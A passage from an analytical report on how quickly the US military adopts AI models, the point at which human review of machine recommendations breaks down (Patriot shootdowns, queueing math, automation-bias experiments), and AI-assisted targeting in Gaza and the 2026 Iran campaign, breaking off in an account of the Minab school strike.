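If the army waited for the test before fielding each model, the middle column would fall to zero, but each model would be 12 weeks old on arrival instead of four. The right-hand column would not change, because operators would still have each model for the same length of time. Faster testing would not help them learn each model either.

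Operators gain experience only if they keep a model longer or learn it faster. If models arrive every 13 weeks and the army adopts every other one, it moves up to the 26-week row, but its operators sometimes use a model that is 30 weeks old. If it adopted every model, they would never use one older than 17 weeks. If most of what operators know about one version still applies to the next, they might need only six weeks to learn it. The figures in the right-hand column would then be 46, 20, 7 and 1.5.

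Each extra vendor adds to the testing work. If one vendor releases a model every 26 weeks, testing its models takes 24 weeks of a team's time each year. Testing models from eight such vendors would take 192 weeks, enough to keep four teams busy all year.

### How quickly the US military has changed models

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said other models would soon follow. Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT arrived on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). In June, OpenAI still expected to join the platform in early July, according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that approval followed months of security testing.

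The nearly nine-month wait shows how far practice can lag behind an order to hurry. It does not show that the department broke the 30-day rule, because connecting a new vendor takes more work than updating a model already on the platform. People also may not have learned much about the model's mistakes during those months. The security approval covers the handling of sensitive unclassified data, and a system can protect data well and still give wrong answers.

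The department replaced models on its classified networks more quickly. Around the start of March it ordered personnel to remove Anthropic's products, after the company insisted on limits to how the military could use them. Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other vendors by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Maven Smart System, which helps staffs find and rank targets, had switched months earlier. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than either, but users may miss errors in a model they like.

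Basic access spread even faster. GenAI.mil grew from 80,000 users at launch to 1.5 million six months later, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. By early July it had almost 1.7 million, according to Kelley (2026) in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. That is more than half of the roughly three million people the platform is meant to serve. Constantin described the 1.5 million as daily users, but if the count includes everyone who has ever logged in, it is much weaker evidence of how people work.

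One official told Vincent that they could do as much in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let the official build agents or use AI inside an email inbox. Many people had gained access to a chatbot within months but still lacked the tools that might change how they work.

### Slow adoption as time to adapt

That gap supports the view of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society, but think human and organisational change will limit the pace more than progress in the models will. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI is a "normal" technology in the way that electricity and the internet are.

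In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. Armies face similar obstacles. A new model cannot change how a brigade fights until someone has connected it to the brigade's sensors, cleared it for secret data, rewritten the procedures and trained the staff. If that takes two years, the army has two years to study the risks, even if vendors release ten models in the meantime. On this view, the left-hand column of the table should show how often the army changes the tools it depends on, which may be much less often than vendors release models.

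Kapoor and colleagues wrote that slowing change can allow time to shape a technology, but that people who make preserving the status quo a goal obstruct progress. They would ask whether institutions can make trials faster without making them worse.

They were not writing about armed forces, where a commander can remove some of the obstacles by order. The Barrier Removal Board can waive any test that the law does not require, whereas a hospital cannot skip clinical trials for a new drug.

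It also matters which part of the organisation is slow. Delays in connecting a model to weapons protect people if testers and trainers use the time. But more than a million people had access to GenAI.mil before the government's standard test methods and training curriculum were due. If testing and training are the slowest parts of adoption, people will depend on a model before they know how to check it.

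### Delay as the greater risk

Hegseth argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If an enemy uses current models and American troops use last year's, the caution of people far from the fighting puts those troops at greater risk. Michael made a similar argument about depending on a single vendor, whose model might fall behind. Trump wrote that America's competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight. If so, American delay would not mean that wars are fought more carefully overall.

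Outside the government, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argued that adoption will decide whether the American or the Chinese military wins the AI race. It also argued that adopting AI quickly does not require giving up responsible use. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who worry that institutions will be too slow, also want governments to remove bureaucratic obstacles to using advanced AI.

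An army that waits for testing to finish also delays learning, because its operators would find a model's faults by using it. Hegseth wants feedback from operators within days. Another official told Vincent that staff may not bring work to the office unless they have run it through AI at least once, partly to force them to learn.

This works well when mistakes do little harm and are found quickly. A travel form that a model fills in wrongly is sent back, but if the model mislabels the truck and the brigade attacks it, the people who could report the mistake may be dead, and the brigade may never find out.

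Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk, so it is hard to know how much delay would be too much. Kane and Chaudhry argue that skipping evaluation could even slow adoption, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has identified, and then work around it.

### Evidence that could decide between them

The department could record four dates for each model: when it was released, when it reached a unit, when testing ended, and when staff stopped repeating its work by hand. Slow adoption is giving the military time to adapt if staff usually keep repeating the work until well after testing ends, but not if they start to depend on models while testing is still under way.

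The replacement of Anthropic's models in Maven could also be used to test how quickly users adapt. Investigators could compare the share of the system's wrong recommendations that users caught before the change, just after it and several months later. If the share fell for two weeks and then recovered, most of what users knew about the old model still applied, and frequent updates would do little harm. If it took four months to recover, users who got a new model every quarter would always be inexperienced with it.

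An exercise could measure how much delay matters by giving one side the latest model and the other a model six months older, then swapping them. If the side with the older model did clearly worse, that would support Hegseth. If the results were about the same, the army would have time to finish its tests. Hegseth has already ordered a funding review of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI, so there should be many opportunities to run this comparison.

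## At what point does human review stop working?

Human review works when people catch enough of the machine's mistakes early enough to change what happens. It can fail because a single decision allows too little time for review, or because decisions that are easy individually arrive faster than people can handle them. Even officers who know a model's typical faults need time to look for them in each recommendation.

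These problems need different remedies. A second officer is little help to a missile crew with eight seconds to decide, because two people don't understand a radar screen twice as fast as one. But an officer with sixty trucks to check in an hour could give half of them to a colleague.

### How long people take to understand a situation

To judge a recommendation, people need all three levels of situational awareness: perception, comprehension and projection. A radar operator may perceive a new symbol almost at once. Comprehension takes longer, because the symbol could be a missile or a friendly aircraft whose identification signal has failed. Projection means estimating where the object will be in half a minute. An operator who has only perceived the symbol can press a button in time but has little basis for deciding whether to do so.

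Some of the most detailed measurements come from cars. A conditionally automated car drives itself until it meets a situation it can't handle, then signals the driver, who may be watching a video, to take over. The time budget is the number of seconds the driver has before the automation disengages or the car hits something.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on such takeovers. They counted takeover time from the signal to the driver's first deliberate use of the wheel or brake. One analysis of 520 cases found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers generally responded faster when danger was close, and more slowly when they had been doing something mentally demanding. Some drivers took far longer than the average, so a time limit based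 on the average would be too short for them.

A driver can have control of the car without understanding the road. In studies that Liang and colleagues cite, the time drivers took to get physically ready, for example by putting their hands on the wheel, hardly varied between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. Becoming aware of the traffic takes longer. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed people traffic videos of up to 20 seconds and then tested what they had taken in. Their accuracy about the layout of the traffic levelled off at 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of relative speeds kept improving up to 20 seconds. Someone who takes the wheel after three seconds may therefore steer for a while before knowing how fast the other cars are moving.

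Several experiments tested what happens when the budget is short:

- *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) gave every driver seven seconds, on roads that ranged from empty to 20 vehicles per kilometre. The drivers also did memory tasks of varying difficulty. Seven seconds was often too short for a safe and comfortable takeover, especially in complex conditions.
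- In *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, drivers with less time reacted sooner, but they handled the car more violently and took over less well.
- The designers of the *PADA-AD Test* cut the budget from 8 seconds to 5.5 for a group of 20 drivers. Compared with drivers in an earlier study, this group reacted faster and more strongly, and had an even stronger tendency to brake first. The designers also changed the speed of the traffic behind, so the shorter budget may not explain the whole difference.

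People seem to save time by thinking less and falling back on a standard response. Drivers usually brake, which is often sensible. A missile crew's standard response depends on its training and may be to fire.

Liang and colleagues found that takeovers improve as the time budget grows beyond what the driver needs, but get worse if it becomes too long. Drivers may lose alertness or mistake an early signal for a false alarm. They therefore recommend predicting how long each driver will need in a given situation and adding a margin.

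Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* also uses these results as part of its case for a five-second minimum before lethal engagements, but driving differs from target identification. A driver can see the obstacle through the windscreen, while a radar operator sees only a symbol drawn by the same system whose judgement the operator is supposed to check. Identification may therefore take longer than the driving figures suggest. On the other hand, an alert crew is already watching the screen, so it doesn't lose time switching its attention as a driver watching a film does.

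Some very fast tasks are safer when people don't intervene. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots on US aircraft carriers. The Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, and both times people had the chance to prevent it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that the system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where it is far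 easier to confuse one object with another.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on a Patriot crew's radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The battery sent a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

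The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Singer wrote that they had a few seconds, and Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that they had less than ten seconds. The board's figure deserves more weight because it had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

A minute is far longer than any budget in the driving experiments, but the crew had little evidence to consider in that time:

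- Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.
- They had not loaded the codes for one of the identification signals that coalition aircraft used.
- The Tornado's own identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about, most likely a loss of power.
- The criteria in Patriot's computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.

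The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have brought new evidence, so it would have helped even if nobody had used the time to think. But the crew believed a missile was heading for them, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that blamed 12 years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles and said some of the skills needed for situational awareness had "atrophied".

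After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before each launch. As Hawley describes it, they left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference created a false ballistic missile on the screen. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to hit, and the interceptor's own seeker locked onto a US Navy F-18 instead, killing the pilot.

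Commanders had added a human check, but the person responsible for it did not know, or had forgotten, that the order would fire a missile. A few more seconds would have helped only if someone had used them to tell that person.

An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

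The system's low overall error rate also helps to explain why the crews trusted it. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30-day campaign, and Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. The two aircraft lost amount to about one for every 20,000 sorties, an error rate of 0.005 percent. But Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counted only 11 engagements by American batteries in all, so friendly aircraft were the victims in 18 percent of them. A system that is rarely wrong overall can therefore still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it recommends firing.

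The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley agreed that the Army had trusted the system naively, but doubted that people could supervise it reliably, because they are bad at staying alert when almost nothing happens. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's investigation, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army later added oversight and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

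Review by a higher authority could also be too slow. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so in Hawley's view the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, so the effect of the delay is unknown.

### When there are too many decisions

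Each Patriot crew had one urgent track to judge. An officer who reviews trucks may have plenty of time for any single truck but not for all of them. Utilisation measures how busy the reviewers are:

U = λ × s ÷ n

Here λ is the number of cases that arrive per hour, s is the number of hours each review takes, and n is the number of reviewers. If one officer receives three cases an hour and each takes ten minutes, the officer is busy half the time, so utilisation is 50 percent.

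Cases don't arrive at regular intervals, so some have to wait even when the officer is free half the day. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from a case's arrival to the decision is:

T = s ÷ (1 − U)

The model assumes that one reviewer handles cases that arrive at random, and that review times vary widely around the average. The table applies it to reviews that average ten minutes. The last column shows how many cases would take longer than twenty minutes, the time the rocket launcher in the earlier example stayed under the trees.

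| Cases per hour | Utilisation | Average time to a decision | Decisions that take over 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes | 37% |
| 4.2 | 70% | 33 minutes | 55% |
| 4.8 | 80% | 50 minutes | 67% |
| 5.4 | 90% | 100 minutes | 82% |
| 5.7 | 95% | 200 minutes | 90% |

Between the first row and the fourth, the number of cases rises by 80 percent and the average delay becomes five times as long. The officer still has ten minutes for each truck and, in theory, some time to spare, but more than four out of five decisions come too late for a target that leaves after twenty minutes.

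If more than six cases arrive each hour, the officer can never catch up. At ten an hour, the backlog grows by four every hour and reaches 32 trucks by the end of an eight-hour shift.

Adding people shortens delays even if each person stays just as busy. If two officers shared one queue and were each busy 90 percent of the time, a case would take an average of 53 minutes, including the wait, instead of 100, because it would wait only when both were busy. But the officers have to be able to do each other's work. If only one of them can read radar images, all the radar cases still have to wait for that officer.

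Shorter reviews cut the delay even more. If the officer in the 90 percent row spends five minutes on each truck instead of ten, utilisation falls to 45 percent and the average time to a decision drops from 100 minutes to nine. A commander who looks only at the delay would see a large improvement. But the officer would miss mistakes that the other five minutes would have caught, and those mistakes may never appear in any record.

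The model also assumes that people work equally well however busy they are. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested this in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007). In their simulation, 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent targets. With 16 missiles, their performance and situational awareness fell significantly. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance drops markedly once operators are busy more than about 70 percent of the time.

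That figure is a useful warning, but it comes from one kind of task, in which the missiles flew themselves and the operators only had to redirect them. An officer who has to identify each target from poor video may reach the limit with far fewer cases.

In a saturation attack, when an enemy fires many missiles at once, a crew faces more decisions than it has time to make. Hawley, despite his doubts about automation, thinks near-autonomous operation is clearly necessary in such an attack. Operators who insisted on controlling each shot could be overwhelmed.

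### What overloaded people do

Queueing models assume that a reviewer keeps working the same way as the backlog grows. Hill and Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, expect people to behave differently. They make their argument in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, named after a scene in the television comedy *I Love Lucy*. Two women have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that moves faster and faster. When they fall behind, they stuff the chocolates into their mouths and clothes. Their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

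In Hill and Gerras's account, officers who cannot keep up can ask for help, give up or improvise. Help may be unavailable when everyone is overloaded, and giving up goes against military culture. Most will therefore improvise in one or more of three ways.

Officers may approve a whole list at once instead of deciding on each item separately. If each label has a 98 percent chance of being right and errors are independent, about one in three lists of 20 trucks will include at least one that the software mislabelled.

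They may also defer to the machine, accepting its recommendations without the checks that the procedure requires.

Officers with a backlog may also change the machine's settings without permission. An officer could lower the priority of some cases, extend the deadline for a response, hide details to make each case quicker to read, or let the software handle more cases alone. Each change eases the officer's backlog but may cause problems for other units that depend on the timing and quality of those decisions.

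This is mostly argument. Hill and Gerras support the point about deference with an Israeli intelligence officer's account of approving targets in about twenty seconds each. They give no military cases of bundling or unauthorised changes to settings, and no figures for how often any of the three happens.

Commanders' decision to put Patriot launchers on standby in 2003 shows how a quick fix can make a system behave in a way that its users don't expect. It is only a partial parallel to officers secretly clearing a backlog, because the change was authorised and was meant to slow the system down.

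Hill and Gerras conclude that weapons able to kill without a human decision are probably inevitable. This assumes that the people making decisions can't slow the flow. That is reasonable during a missile attack, when the enemy sets the pace. But if the brigade's own software generates the list of trucks, the brigade can decide how many the officer sees. It could include only trucks with a score above 90 percent, or only those near its own troops. Some launchers would escape, but the officer would have time to check the trucks on the list.

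The supervisor in the television scene speeds up the belt because the workers have hidden their failure, and that problem is easier to fix. If officers could report, without being punished, that they had approved a list they hadn't checked, their commanders would at least know that review had stopped.

### Experiments on automation bias

Hill and Gerras assume that people under pressure will accept too much of what the machine recommends. Experiments have measured how often people follow wrong advice, though not yet under realistic pressure.

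For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds. In each test round they gave an answer. In most, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether the adviser had completed "extensive testing and training" or was still going through it.

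Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20 percent chance of switching. The chance rose to 25 percent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. A little familiarity may make people too willing to rely on AI, but these rates don't measure how often people relied on it wrongly, because about half of the advice was correct and so many of the changes were improvements.

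People's confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice round right switched their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they counted mistakes in rounds where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer and the picture showed enough to settle the question.

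The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. These figures understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because the total includes rounds in which the advice was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

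Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the comparison can't prove it because the groups also differed in other ways. The cadets volunteered for the survey in 2025, while the public took part in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely known. The cadets came from one country and the public from nine. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice rounds correct against the public's 52 percent. The statistical adjustment for skill reduces this last problem but may not remove it.

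Both groups far more often made the opposite mistake of sticking with a wrong answer despite correct AI advice. The cadets did this in 44.4 percent of the rounds, and the public in 45.1 percent. This mistake can also be deadly. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

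Neither experiment shows what time pressure does by itself. Participants had ten seconds to identify an aircraft in the easier rounds and seven in the harder ones, but the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which the shorter time, the poorer picture or tiredness could have caused. The main comparison between cadets and the public used only the easier rounds, so it does not measure the effect of having less time.

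Horowitz and Kahn considered it well established that time pressure increases automation bias, so they did not set out to study time limits. Their results neither confirm nor contradict that effect. To measure it on this task, researchers would have to show people the same pictures with the same advice and change only the time limit.

The experiments probably also understate how much people would trust a good tool. The advice was wrong about half the time, while a targeting system an army had accepted for service should be wrong much less often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate. After hundreds of correct labels, an officer has less reason to examine the next one closely. A better model could therefore make fewer mistakes, but people could be less likely to catch them.

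### What sets the limit

The point at which human review stops working depends on at least five things: the time available, the volume of cases, the complexity of each one, whether people can reverse the decision, and whether they have evidence that doesn't come from the machine. No single number of seconds or cases therefore marks the limit. Drivers often start to take control within three seconds, while the Patriot crew had about a minute and still shot down a friendly aircraft.

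Extra time is useful only if people can use it to look at something else, call someone who knows the area, or wait for the situation to change. An officer who can watch the drone's video may see within ten seconds that the supposed launcher is towing a hay trailer, but one who sees only the 92 percent score could study it for ten minutes and learn nothing more.

An officer has to take in more of that evidence when a case is complex. A lone truck on an open road may need only a glance, but a truck beside a school may need a call to another unit and a look at earlier footage. If reviews take ten minutes on average across both kinds of case, that figure doesn't show whether the cases that most need care got more time. A busy officer may give them the same few minutes as the rest.

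When a decision can be reversed, people have a second chance to catch a mistake. If an officer approves a bad route for a supply convoy, the drivers can report the problem and turn round, so review continues after the decision. A Patriot operator can abort an interceptor in flight, but has only moments to notice the mistake. Review can't help the people in a truck after a shell has hit it.

The variables also affect one another. A commander who doubles the number of cases leaves officers less time for each and pushes them towards the evidence that is quickest to read, which is usually the machine's own score. Adding reviewers allows more time per case but doesn't give them better evidence. If they are also given the video, each review takes longer and the queue grows again.

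The value of review also depends on which mistakes do more harm. Suppose the software makes 100 identifications, two of them wrong. A hurried reviewer catches one mistake but also rejects five of the 98 correct identifications. If the software is identifying truck-mounted launchers to shell near a village, the review spares one misidentified truck and lets five launchers escape, which a commander might well accept. If it is identifying incoming rockets to shoot down, the review prevents one mistaken shot but lets five rockets through, and the people below would have been safer without it.

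## What has AI done to the pace of targeting?

Software that finds and ranks targets faster can give reviewers either more time for each target or more targets to review. The US Air Force has measured part of this trade-off in experiments. Israel's bombing of Gaza and the American campaign against Iran in 2026 provide evidence from war, although most of it comes from officials and anonymous sources.

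### The Air Force trials

In 2025 the Air Force ran a series of experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The second, DASH 2, covered one step of the kill chain: choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. Six companies and one military team watched battle management crews do this unaided, then had two weeks to build software to help the crews. In the final demonstrations, the organisers compared the speed, number and quality of solutions with and without the software.

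In an Air Force experiment, AI software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working without it, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. The software was about as accurate as the crews. Two of the companies involved each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 per problem.

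Nobody can read options that quickly. At 20 seconds each, one person would need:

6,000 × 20 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 33 hours

If the software ranked its options, a commander could read only the top five for each problem, which would take 33 minutes. But the software would have set aside the other 98 percent, so the commander would be relying on its ranking as well as its suggestions.

At the same accuracy, producing more options means producing more invalid ones. In one case, 70 percent of the software's recommendations were valid, and the Air Force says a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90 percent. At 70 percent, a batch of 6,000 options would contain 1,800 invalid ones. A crew with the same accuracy that produced a thirtieth as many, or 200, would produce 60 invalid ones.

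In DASH 3, seven teams took on a harder task, working with American, Canadian and British operators to plan whole courses of action, such as a bomber's route to its target and the refuelling and other support it would need. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the software produced plans in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

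The comparison is between the best machine and typical people. If seven equally good systems took the same test, one would still score highest by luck, so the winner's score overstates how good such systems are. Henley doesn't give the other systems' scores or the number of plans the judges examined. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so people added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

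More importantly for decision time, neither account reports how long people took to check the software's plans. The software saved about 18 minutes on each plan, but the crew gained time to think only if checking took less than that. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. The comparison should also include the work of completing those outputs.

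Even so, slow work is not necessarily careful. The human crews had 19 minutes, and more than half of their plans still failed.

### How the Maven Smart System works

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, does similar work in real operations. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding (Hudson, *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, 2026). NATO's own version became fully operational in August (Military Strategy Magazine, *Strategy and AI, Part I*, 2026). About 550 people had used it in exercises at one NATO centre.

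A target passes through Maven in roughly these steps:

1. The software brings together data from satellites, drones, radars, other sensors and intelligence reports.
2. It picks out possible targets, such as a vehicle in an image.
3. Each detection enters a workflow, where military leaders can consider it.
4. The software helps to rank the targets and choose weapons for them.
5. A person decides whether to strike.

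Hudson describes the first two steps, and a CNN story carried by KTVZ describes the third. The fourth comes from senior officials' statements about the war with Iran, which Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, explained one source of Maven's speed in a video Palantir posted in March. The work used to take eight or nine separate systems, and people moved detections between them by hand. Ending those manual transfers saves time without reducing deliberation, because copying coordinates from one screen to another didn't involve any.

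A stronger claim is that Maven cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. It appears in Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. During vetting, people decide whether a target is what its file describes. If that now takes minutes, either the software is doing some of the judging or people have less time for it.

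Neither claim comes from a timed trial. Stanley was promoting the software, and the other figure comes from a general description of how staff work changed. We can't tell from them how much of the time was saved by less copying and how much by less vetting, and the two have very different consequences for people near a target.

Older figures suggest that Maven's output needed a lot of checking. According to Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Bloomberg published those Pentagon figures in 2024, so current software may do much better. The figures are also for single identifications, and a target normally has to pass other checks before anyone attacks it. But if a system with 60 percent accuracy sent reviewers 1,000 objects, about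 400 labels would be wrong, and the reviewers would have to find them.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined Maven's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. The Intercept published the work as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. A rise in deaths after Maven arrived doesn't prove that Maven caused it, because the number and type of strikes may also have changed. But the rise counts against the claim that better data processing had made strikes more precise.

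### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli military used several AI systems to draw up lists of targets in Gaza, according to investigations by +972 Magazine and Local Call. Gospel recommended buildings and other structures, while Lavender marked people as suspected militants. Specialists in the targeting division then approved or rejected the listed targets.

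Amoroso and colleagues report that sources told the magazines automation had raised the division's output "from 50 targets a year to 100 targets a day", a 730-fold increase. Software can't account for all of the increase, because the first figure appears to describe ordinary years and the second a war, when commanders want far more targets and assign more people to finding them.

One source said staff spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The sources also said that the system made what they regarded as errors in about 10 percent of cases, sometimes marking people with only a loose connection to a militant group or none at all. Checking the target's sex would catch such an error only if the person was a woman.

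The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement published by the Guardian in April 2024, it said it does not use an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law.

This dispute is partly about what to call the software and partly about what analysts did. A database that helps analysts connect a person to a militant group can influence their judgment whether or not anyone calls it AI. Commanders could have ordered analysts to verify every target and still accepted a 20-second check as verification. The sources are anonymous and may have described the worst practice they saw. Records of how long analysts spent on each name, and how many they rejected, would be better evidence than either account.

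If the sources were right, at least some of the staff's haste seems to have come from commanders' expectations rather than the number of targets. Spending half an hour on each of 100 targets a day would take 50 hours of work, or about two people on duty around the clock, and a military at war could surely have found them. This calculation applies only to the figure of 100 a day, which comes from reporting on Gospel, and Lavender's workload may have been much larger.

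Incentives would have mattered too. Amoroso and colleagues point out that officers who override the software can expect personal blame if they are wrong, whereas those who approve a bad recommendation can blame the software. So an officer with half an hour to spare might still approve the target.

### The 2026 campaign against Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Kane and Chaudhry write that in the first 24 hours US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets. They say the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of 342 a day. Hudson gives a total of 13,500 strikes and writes that Maven supported almost all of them.

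Accounts of Claude's role differ. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News, for *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*, that the military used Claude extensively in Iran but that Claude did not draw up target lists. Anthropic has an interest in people believing that version. Both accounts could be partly right if Claude sorted and summarised targets that analysts or other software had already nominated.

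The comparison with 2003 shows that the pace rose, but it doesn't isolate AI's effect either, because the weapons, the available forces and the amount of intelligence collected beforehand all differed.

The number of people needed to review the targets depends mainly on how long each review takes:

R = N × t ÷ 24

R is the number of reviewers who must be working at any moment, N is the number of targets a day, and t is the time per review in hours. The table includes the campaign's daily average, which counts each strike as one target, although some targets take several strikes. The last row uses a claim from the book *Project Maven*, cited by Kane and Chaudhry, that the system has accelerated targeting to 5,000 targets in a day.

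| Targets per day | Reviewers on duty at 30 minutes each | Reviewers on duty at 20 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 | 0.02 |
| 342 | 7.1 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 20.8 | 0.23 |
| 5,000 | 104 | 1.2 |

Reviewing 1,000 targets a day for half an hour each would keep about 21 people busy at all times. If each review took 20 seconds, one person could approve the whole list in under six hours.

The actual staff would need to be larger, since people sleep and delays grow quickly when reviewers are busy all the time. If each reviewer were busy 70 percent of the time, the half-hour standard would require about 30 people on duty, or 90 in three shifts. They would also need access to secret intelligence and training to interpret it, so the military couldn't recruit them in a week. But 90 people is a small number for a force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day, and it could review each target carefully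 if it planned the staffing before the war.

Analysts could have checked many of the targets before the war. They can review a headquarters or a naval base months ahead and look again the day before, but a mobile launcher may move while someone reads the file. The daily figures don't separate fixed targets from mobile ones, so they can't show how many of the 1,000 decisions were urgent.

### The strike on the school in Minab

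On the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk missiles struck Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood beside a naval base, which appears to have been the intended target.

The error had been building up for years:

- In 2013, satellite images showed the school and a Revolutionary Guard base in the same compound.
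- By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance.
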